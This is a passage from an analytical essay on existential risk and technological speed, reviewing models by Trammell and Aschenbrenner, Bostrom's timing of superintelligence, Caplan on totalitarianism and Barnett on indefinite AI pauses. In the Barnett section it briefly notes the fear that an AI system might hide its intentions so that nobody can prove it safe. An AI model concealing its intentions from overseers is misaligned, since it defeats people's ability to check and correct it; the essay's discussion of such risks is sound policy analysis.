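The argument so far applies to state risk, the danger from having technologies. If the danger is instead transition risk, which comes from developing them, speed may make no difference. Commenters raised this about the first draft in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, using Bostrom's urn of inventions, in which the black balls are the catastrophic ones. Drawing balls faster brings a black one out sooner but doesn't change how many there are.

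Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress could be more dangerous. They let the hazard rate, which is the risk of disaster per unit of time, rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The danger of each step is then proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1, since a faster step also takes less time. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the danger of each invention, so acceleration leaves the total risk unchanged. Acceleration lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, as might happen if laboratories running many experiments at once made more mistakes.

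Policy can also change this result, because a planner who expects rapid progress to bring more danger spends more on safety. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this very generous limit, because their formula assumes that the price of a safety measure doesn't depend on how many experiments it covers. That is true of monitoring waste water for new diseases but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

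The real world presumably has both kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate of growth can be finite when extra speed makes each step riskier, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

To see why, take the earlier example, in which state risk added up to 0.4 at normal speed. Suppose transition risk adds 0.1 at that speed and grows in proportion to speed. If *s* is the speed relative to normal, cumulative risk is 0.4/*s* + 0.1*s*. The total is 0.85 at half speed, 0.5 at normal speed, 0.4 at double speed and 0.5 again at quadruple speed, so double speed is safest. As *s* approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so a complete stop never minimises the risk.

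But if transition risk at normal speed is 1.6 instead of 0.1, the safest speed is half of normal, which is still positive growth but would require a drastic slowdown. So the finding that the safest rate is positive counts against stopping altogether, but it is much less useful for judging whether the world is now moving too fast or too slowly. Settling that would require measuring how much danger comes from existing technologies and how much from new ones, which nobody has done. 2PM, a business publication, tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," which goes well beyond the evidence.

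### When faster progress backfires

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose the hazard rate is *A* multiplied by *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* stands for policies and tools that make the world safer. Suppose also that *x* improves on a fixed schedule, as (1 + *t*)^(−2), however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity is certain to destroy itself.

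Extending the example to the case where technology doesn't grow at all gives a cumulative risk of only 1 and a 37% chance of survival, so permanent stagnation is safer than either kind of growth. The dispute depends on what makes the world safer. If wealth and technology do, slowing down postpones safety. But if safety depends on something that takes a certain number of years whatever the growth rate, such as building trust between rival governments, slowing technology lets safety catch up. Both are surely true to some extent, since better biology produces vaccines sooner, but it isn't obvious that technical progress speeds up treaties.

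The central result also applies only when all technology speeds up together, so it doesn't support accelerating the dangerous parts alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down science as a whole.

Commenters on the first draft applied this to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One cited an argument by Wei Dai, who writes on AI risk, that safe AI of this kind is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would leave more time for safety work. Yudkowsky had added that work on an unsafe system is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If they are right, general economic growth helps unsafe AI more than safe AI, because it makes money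 and computers more plentiful.

Most real proposals for strict global regulation would restrict technologies seen as dangerous but not protective ones. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would restrict AI and leave vaccines alone. A model of technology as a whole can't show that such a treaty would make the world more dangerous, though it is much better evidence against a world authority that slowed all research.

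The argument also depends on somebody choosing the best policy. No actual government has the planner's job, and every country would rather others paid for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, notes that the danger will fall as wealth grows unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. Growiec and Prettner also test cautious assumptions under which the hazard rate keeps rising with consumption, but only slowly or up to a limit, and they still get sharp warnings about extinction.

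Present spending suggests that the failure is already large. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06% of the world's consumption, would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if this is right, β is 87 or more, at least for small sacrifices, rather than the 2 in their simulation. Their planner would then already be spending on safety. Yet the philosopher Toby Ord put worldwide spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider that figure far too low as a measure of total effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending against smaller disasters. But even a hundred times as much would be only a quarter of the annual spending in Shulman and Thornley's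 estimate.

They answer that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching safety sooner. This reply is better than it may sound, because if governments never respond to danger and technology keeps adding to it, humanity is doomed at any speed and a slowdown only delays the disaster. Slowing down improves the chance of lasting survival when governments learn to manage danger at their own pace. That seems a fair description of much of the twentieth century, although nobody has shown that it is true in general.

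### Has anyone shown that the danger will pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Many people who think existential risk is high today also believe it will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) called this belief probably false in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

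The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 20% in every century forever, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds only a tenth of a century to that expectation, because some later catastrophe will probably destroy whatever the effort saved. If the danger lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the same cut adds about 16 centuries, but if the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, it adds only 0.4 of a century. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger will be over after the weekend, but if it will last all year, the person might as well enjoy the time left.

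If the danger never passes, neither costly regulation nor growth can secure a long future, which weakens the case for both equally. Regulation could still protect people in this century and the next.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts it for several reasons. In the 2020 model, consumption drives the danger. That fits climate change, but people who expect an existential catastrophe mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology improves, however much people consume. He also doubts that moving workers and research into safety always helps. Protecting the Earth from asteroids, for example, would require learning to deflect them, and Ord, among others, thinks this research would be a bad idea because the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, Thorstad doubts that politicians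 with short terms in office would choose the planner's policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a footnote that Thorstad criticised their earlier draft, but they believe their present model is robust to his criticism. They are right about consumption, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly. The point about asteroids is harder to dismiss. Their condition that β must be greater than α amounts to assuming that a growing society can always reduce danger by spending more on safety, and it can't if safety research is itself dangerous enough. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, had already objected that humanity's survival there depended on two numbers in an assumed equation with little evidence for it. The equation has changed, but the outcome still depends on two numbers. As for Thorstad's doubt about politicians, Trammell and Aschenbrenner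 list the assumption of optimal policy among their own caveats.

They have shown, more rigorously than anyone before them, how a time of perils could come about even with a fairly short-sighted planner. No model can establish whether the world is in one, because that is an empirical question.

### A temporary halt and a permanent one

In the basic model, a temporary halt adds risk equal to the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the halt. In the simulation, stopping for ten years today would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. The effect also depends on when the halt happens. In the invented example with two dangerous stages, a 20-year halt during the first stage would lower the chance of survival from 67% to 66%, while one during the second would lower it to 63%.

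Those figures are based on the assumption that nobody learns anything during the halt. If people spent 20 years at the first stage finding out how to make the second one safer, they would break even by reducing its danger by only a fifteenth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such learning for AI. In its model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been. If that cut applied to all of the 75% risk that the paper assumes at full speed, the risk would drop to about 39%, plus any risk from the year of waiting. But the figure for learning is an assumption, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

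If all technology halts permanently, however, learning helps only if it brings the danger down towards zero. Very slow growth can also be fatal. With the simulation's parameters, technology has to keep growing faster than the fifth power of time, so linear growth would not be enough. The exception is a world where all the danger comes from new inventions rather than existing ones, in which case stopping forever would be the safest choice.

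A permanent ban on a single technology is harder to judge, since everything else can go on improving. Whether the ban lowers risk depends on how dangerous it would be to develop the technology and whether doing so would end other dangers. Suppose that developing superintelligent AI carried a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, and that success would remove a background danger of 0.1% a year. A ban would then be the safer choice for about 50 years and the more dangerous one after that, unless something else removed the background danger first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developing superintelligent AI would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. On their estimate, a ban would remain the safer choice for centuries or millennia.

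## The case that delay costs the lives of people now living

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives perhaps the largest estimate of the lives lost through delay. It assumes that people eventually settle the local supercluster of galaxies, which has roughly 10^13 stars, and that an average star can support ten billion people. About 10^23 people would then be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of about 100 trillion potential lives. The estimate takes the impersonal view, since nearly all of these people will never exist unless the settlement happens.

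Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, and that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase now usually mean the cost of extinction, not of delay.

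*On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) argues that speed may be worth even less than that. Ord treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve showing how well things go at each moment, as he also does in his chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Suppose a year of life today is worth 1, a year at the end of human history will be worth 5, and someone brings all progress forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, it skips a year worth 1 and gets an extra year worth 5. But if a future invention will cause the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the year worth 1 without gaining another.

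Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Ord therefore recommends changing which kinds of progress come first instead of speeding up everything. (In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can also make the end less likely to come at all, which would restore the case for speed.)

People alive now have a more urgent reason to care about when new technology arrives. About 62 million people die each year, so if a cure for ageing arrives a year late, roughly that many will die before they can use it.

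### Where the 97% comes from

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will rejuvenate everyone and keep their yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. They would then live another 1,400 years or so on average.

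Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. More generally, if *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after, the condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁*m*₀).

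If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6%.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit would fall to 33%. In that case, someone with 10 years left would gain from the launch at any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left only at a risk below 25%. Bostrom accepts that old, ill and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour less delay.

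The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours.

Another commenter made a more damaging point about a footnote in which Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the probability that everyone does. Under the formula, a 97% chance of killing everybody is then no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second plan monstrous, but a person who cares even slightly about future generations would find the first even worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

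Bostrom replied that the formula shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that reading it as a test of acceptable risk would be "highly misleading". He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the massacre would leave people with very unequal lives. The point about inequality has some merit. The other distinction is weaker, since launching a machine that will probably kill everyone is also a deliberate act, and most of the people at risk would not have agreed to it. His main reply, about the formula, is the best one, but he concedes a great deal by making it, because a rise in average life expectancy then cannot justify the launch by itself.

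### How long to wait

Besides launching the technology now or never, developers could wait until it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes at a rate of 2.5% a year.

Suppose the risk is now 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points and is worthwhile. If research reduced the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting would gain half a point and lose the same 1.25, so launching at once would be better.

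The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the answer is negative, people live longest on average if the launch happens immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. In each cell, the first entry values all future years of life equally and the second discounts them at 3% a year.

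| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | now / now | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

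Without discounting, an early launch is better when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research is slow, people die during a wait that barely reduces the danger. Fast research soon makes the danger so low that waiting longer gains little. A long delay is better when research moves at a speed in between, so that each year helps noticeably but the work takes many years.

Launching after a short wait can still be dangerous. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the best launch date in the undiscounted model is about nine years away, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

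Discounting matters most when research is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries that superintelligence might add are worth much less, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. People may not discount their own survival like this, but anyone who does has a far weaker reason to accept the risk. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, however, discounting partly favours an earlier launch. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best date moves from 29 years away to the present.

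Bostrom also allows for caution. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, so he applies a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, to length of life. This lengthens many of the waits moderately. But a person with that coefficient would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for twice as many years, which seems reckless. More cautious people would wait longer. (Jones, using a different model, also finds that the prospect of lower mortality makes people willing to accept much more danger from AI.)

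The assumed death rate is a bigger problem. A constant 2.5% a year matches an average of 40 remaining years, but it badly overstates how many people die during a short delay. Only about 0.76% of humanity (62 million people) dies each year, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and most of their risk of dying lies decades ahead. Using 0.76% in the undiscounted formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait would be a little shorter in practice, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, but whether the best wait is 8 months or a decade would matter a lot to a regulator.

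Fewer people would also die during a delay if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a world where people are confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Delaying superintelligence for 50 years would then add no more to people's risk of death than a delay of under 10 years does now. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is, and so comes close to assuming in his main tables that it won't happen. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, might also help, though hardly anyone signs up for it.

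### What people want for their children and for humanity

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled that Bostrom, who did so much to make people take extinction seriously, published an analysis that leaves out future generations. Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying makes sense if only existing people matter.

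Häggström also doubts that existing people have the preferences assumed in the models. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. At a minimum, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he is shocked that the paper never discusses consent.

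Replying to similar criticism from other readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral outlook, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies before combining them. On who should decide, he pointed out that a surgeon's patient has the final say and still benefits from an analysis of the odds. But the comparison fails on the final say, because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas one launch would affect everybody.

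He also caused some of the misunderstanding himself. He states his moral assumption clearly near the beginning of the paper, but then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without repeating that this depends on ignoring future generations. A failed operation kills one patient, whereas a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing.

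Bostrom considers people's love for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right for living relatives, but it leaves out people's wish for their children to have children, or for humanity to continue. He says those concerns belong in an analysis from the impersonal view, which he had planned to include but postponed.

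How much people care about humanity's survival is disputed. In the discussion under the paper, defenders of the person-affecting view cited falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Critics replied that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste and that any politician would be horrified if the whole world became infertile. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He is surely right, but people can care much less about posterity than about themselves and still reject his timetable.

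One reader showed this by rebuilding the undiscounted model and supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8 months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which reduces the chance of killing everyone from about 19% to 6%. People who expected to live for a thousand years would not need exceptional altruism to accept that sacrifice.

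On a fully impersonal view, the wait gets much longer, because the reason not to delay is then the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, not the ordinary death rate. If that background risk is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it, the same 20% starting risk justifies waiting about 29 years, until the chance of disaster is just under 1%, but not until it is zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found, to his concern, that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

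The models also leave out fates worse than death. Several commenters feared that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, a 1,400-year life would not always be worth having, and the limit on acceptable risk must be lower.

### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from the time people then wait before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In his illustrations, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

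He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the risk of the system killing everyone is now 50%, the system is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If nobody can change when the system arrives, the best course in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once it exists, by which time the period of rapid progress is over. The launch then comes 6.3 years from now, with a 20% risk. If developers could build the system at once, the best course would be to do so and pause for the same 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by five years and raise the risk to 26%.

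Ordinary deaths over five years total about 310 million. An extra 6 percentage points of risk to 8.2 billion people means about 480 million more expected deaths, so hurrying causes more expected deaths than it prevents. Hurrying is still the better choice in Bostrom's model because he assumes a higher death rate, 2.5% a year, and because in this version life after the launch is twice as good and people are impatient for it.

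The advice to pause late is better supported than the advice to hurry, because a year of testing a finished system probably teaches researchers more than a year of guessing what it will look like. However, the rates of progress are unmeasured assumptions.

Bostrom prefers that the leading developer give up some of its lead to make a late pause, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, much shorter than the 1.3-year pause that often comes out best in his models. For a pause that long, rivals would have to agree to stop too, or governments would have to make them.

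### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. If it exempted national security, the work could move from companies to armed forces, with less openness and a greater risk of coups. Some developers might carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden once it ended.

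Critics object that many items on this list describe failed or badly designed pauses, and that a well-enforced pause would avoid these problems. That is partly true, but strict enforcement has its own dangers. Bostrom argues that a tightly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, since no country would be left where the work could continue, and that the enforcement system might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. With looser enforcement, the least cooperative states would develop the technology.

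A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades would be in their interest, and their successors would have the same reason to wait again. Bostrom worries about this most where one dominant power or an international body has broad discretion over when the ban ends. Otherwise, competition would probably prevent it.

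Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible to build, neither could safely stop alone, but both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. He does not recommend this or any other policy, because his models unrealistically assume that someone can choose the launch date.

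## The case that global control endangers liberty

Bostrom lists global totalitarianism among the ways a worldwide ban could go wrong. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarianism might be a worse disaster than the one the controls were meant to prevent.

Caplan reserves the word "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. He cites estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Mao's China. Authoritarian governments demand less of their subjects and have usually lasted longer.

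The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, but that may have been luck. Caplan asks whether a future regime could learn from their mistakes and achieve stable totalitarianism, meaning total control that lasts for many generations because nothing inside or outside the regime can end it.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan therefore thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

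Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes softened under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin, which demoralised loyal communists everywhere. Later leaders stopped the criticism, but reliable veterans of Stalin's time grew old and scarce. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His moderate reforms got out of control, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and moved the country towards a market economy.

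Caplan argues that these systems fell because officials lost faith in them when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects misery as the cause, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. A regime can hide the success of freer countries by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world and eventually becomes weak enough for its neighbours to overthrow.

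A totalitarian world government would have no other country to conquer it and no better country for its officials to compare it with, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. It might still break apart, and Caplan says that secession would be a danger even to a world divided among a few totalitarian states. He also admits that there is little evidence. The communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together, so they count as roughly one case.

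Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid, and cameras can't identify an official who has privately stopped believing. He worries more about brain scans that could detect such disbelief, genetic engineering for obedience, and longer lives for dictators. A cure for ageing would solve a dictatorship's succession problem, though Caplan says it would be madness to make everyone die of old age for that reason. His argument therefore counts mainly against a world government and much less against the High-tech Panopticon's cameras.

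### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He calls his figures guesswork.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries never falls | 0.1% |
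| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On Econlib (2008), he added that this outcome is probably likelier than most people think.

The number of countries matters far more than any other factor in the table. Caplan's figures also imply at most about a 20% chance that a single world state will form, because a higher chance would push the overall probability above 5%.

The 25% also covers a world government created by a tyrant who conquered every country, so it is not an estimate of what would happen if people deliberately founded one. But Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that it would have at least a modest chance of decaying, and that people would then have no free country left to help them.

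He expects a world government to develop gradually, as the European Union did. For example, a global environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. That is possible, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 and is still an inspectorate that governments often defy.

### Would a long halt to AI need a police state?

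Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) raises a similar worry about AI. Barnett focuses on pauses with no fixed end and says he is quite uncertain about short ones.

Barnett starts with the risk that a temporary halt would become indefinite. He estimates a 10 to 50% chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than a decade and have no predictable end. In 2011 Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. With AI, people mainly fear that a system will hide its intentions, so nobody may be able to prove that a new one is safe. But scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the American government later lifted its 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Barnett's point about proof is stronger than his historical examples.

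Next, he argues that countries would have a huge incentive to cheat. Governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and a country that built advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* adds a military reason, since neither Washington nor Beijing would want to stop unless it could confirm that the other had. But running a tax haven doesn't threaten a country's survival, and leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them too would have little reason to cheat. This part of his argument therefore depends on how many governments come to believe that it would.

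Barnett's most important claim is that the training a treaty would forbid keeps getting cheaper. He cites an estimate that 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ceiling at the same level, which cost about $1 million to reach in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and in computer vision, better algorithms have halved the computation needed about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, the $1 million cost would fall to about $6. With hardware progress alone, it would fall to about $60,000.

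Most of the fall would therefore come from ideas, which inspectors can't confine to a factory. Barnett concludes that a halt would require monitoring and policing what people normally consider free speech, and that after a few decades only a global police state could plausibly sustain the halt.

The arithmetic assumes that research continues at full speed despite the ban. If the ban slowed both trends to a tenth of their former rates, the cost would still be about $300,000 after ten years and would take a century to fall to $6. Strict control of the few factories that make advanced chips could also replace much of the surveillance of individuals for a long time. Barnett is probably right about a halt lasting generations, but much less so about one lasting 20 years.

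Falling costs can also be a reason to act early, because waiting would mean regulating more people later. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments may, without noticing, lose the ability to restrain AI. He proposes measures that would preserve that ability and cost relatively little now.

One commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay argued that supporting a halt to AI barely raises the risk of totalitarianism, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the halt if it could survive only under a totalitarian regime. Barnett replied that it is odd to call totalitarianism extremely unlikely when about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That figure shows that tyranny is common, but not that countries would accept it to stop AI. An unenforceable ban is more likely to fail than to lead to totalitarianism.

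### Liberty and progress as protection

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further than Barnett and argues that free societies are better at surviving dangerous inventions. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he points out that surveillance is only one possible remedy for an engineered plague. Very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems would also work. If every black ball in Bostrom's urn has such an antidote, people should want to draw many balls at once, because the antidote may arrive with the danger. Drawing faster also shortens the wait if the antidote comes later.

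The benefit of drawing many balls at once may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out before the black ball or in the same handful about 55% of the time. An antidote also has to reach people before it protects them, and a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a virus does to spread.

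Defensive technologies can be dangerous themselves. Huemer (2020) observes that the more potent a technology is for good, the more potent it usually is for harm, as with a knife that cuts both broccoli and flesh. If so, developing more technologies produces more weapons as well as more defences.

Tabarrok is more persuasive about governments. Bostrom argues that a world authority could prevent certain disasters, but Tabarrok doubts that it would. Governments already have the power to tax pollution, and many subsidise fossil fuels instead because the beneficiaries are organised and the victims are not. Such groups would have even more to gain from controlling a world authority. To stay in power, the authority would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might create rivals, and develop dangerous weapons and AI for its own use.

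States also have the worst record of mass killing. Tabarrok notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. By Caplan's figures, a quarter of Cambodia's population died in about three years under the Khmer Rouge. A world government that killed the same share of its people would easily pass Bostrom's threshold for a global catastrophe.

But Tabarrok does not reject all international control. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and thinks modest policing of the most dangerous technologies might help.

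### Repression and people who want destruction

Bostrom's case for policing rests partly on the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that repression creates more of them. Ye Wenjie, a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes tyranny, tyranny creates more people like her, and governments respond with more surveillance.

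Ćirković's main example is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many more attackers repression would create. The sect Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. A police force that stopped 99% of attacks would also reduce the danger unless repression multiplied the number of attackers by at least 100. The worst period might be the early years, when surveillance was harsh enough to create enemies but too patchy to catch them. He accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

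### Thiel's lectures

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, expresses this fear in religious terms. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes recordings of four lectures in which he predicts that the Antichrist will win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". Thiel calls this figure "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He says Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg are its "legionnaires" because they want a world government to halt science. He also sees tax treaties, financial surveillance and international sanctions as early parts of such a system.

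According to *EA as Antichrist*, a forum essay on Thiel's ideas, he believes stagnation leads to conflict because people fight over a fixed stock of resources, and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. He therefore wants the world to accept more technological risk.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. This resemblance doesn't make Thiel wrong, and Lichtenberg doesn't call him insincere. Lichtenberg's better objection is that nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist.

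### Replies from the defenders of control

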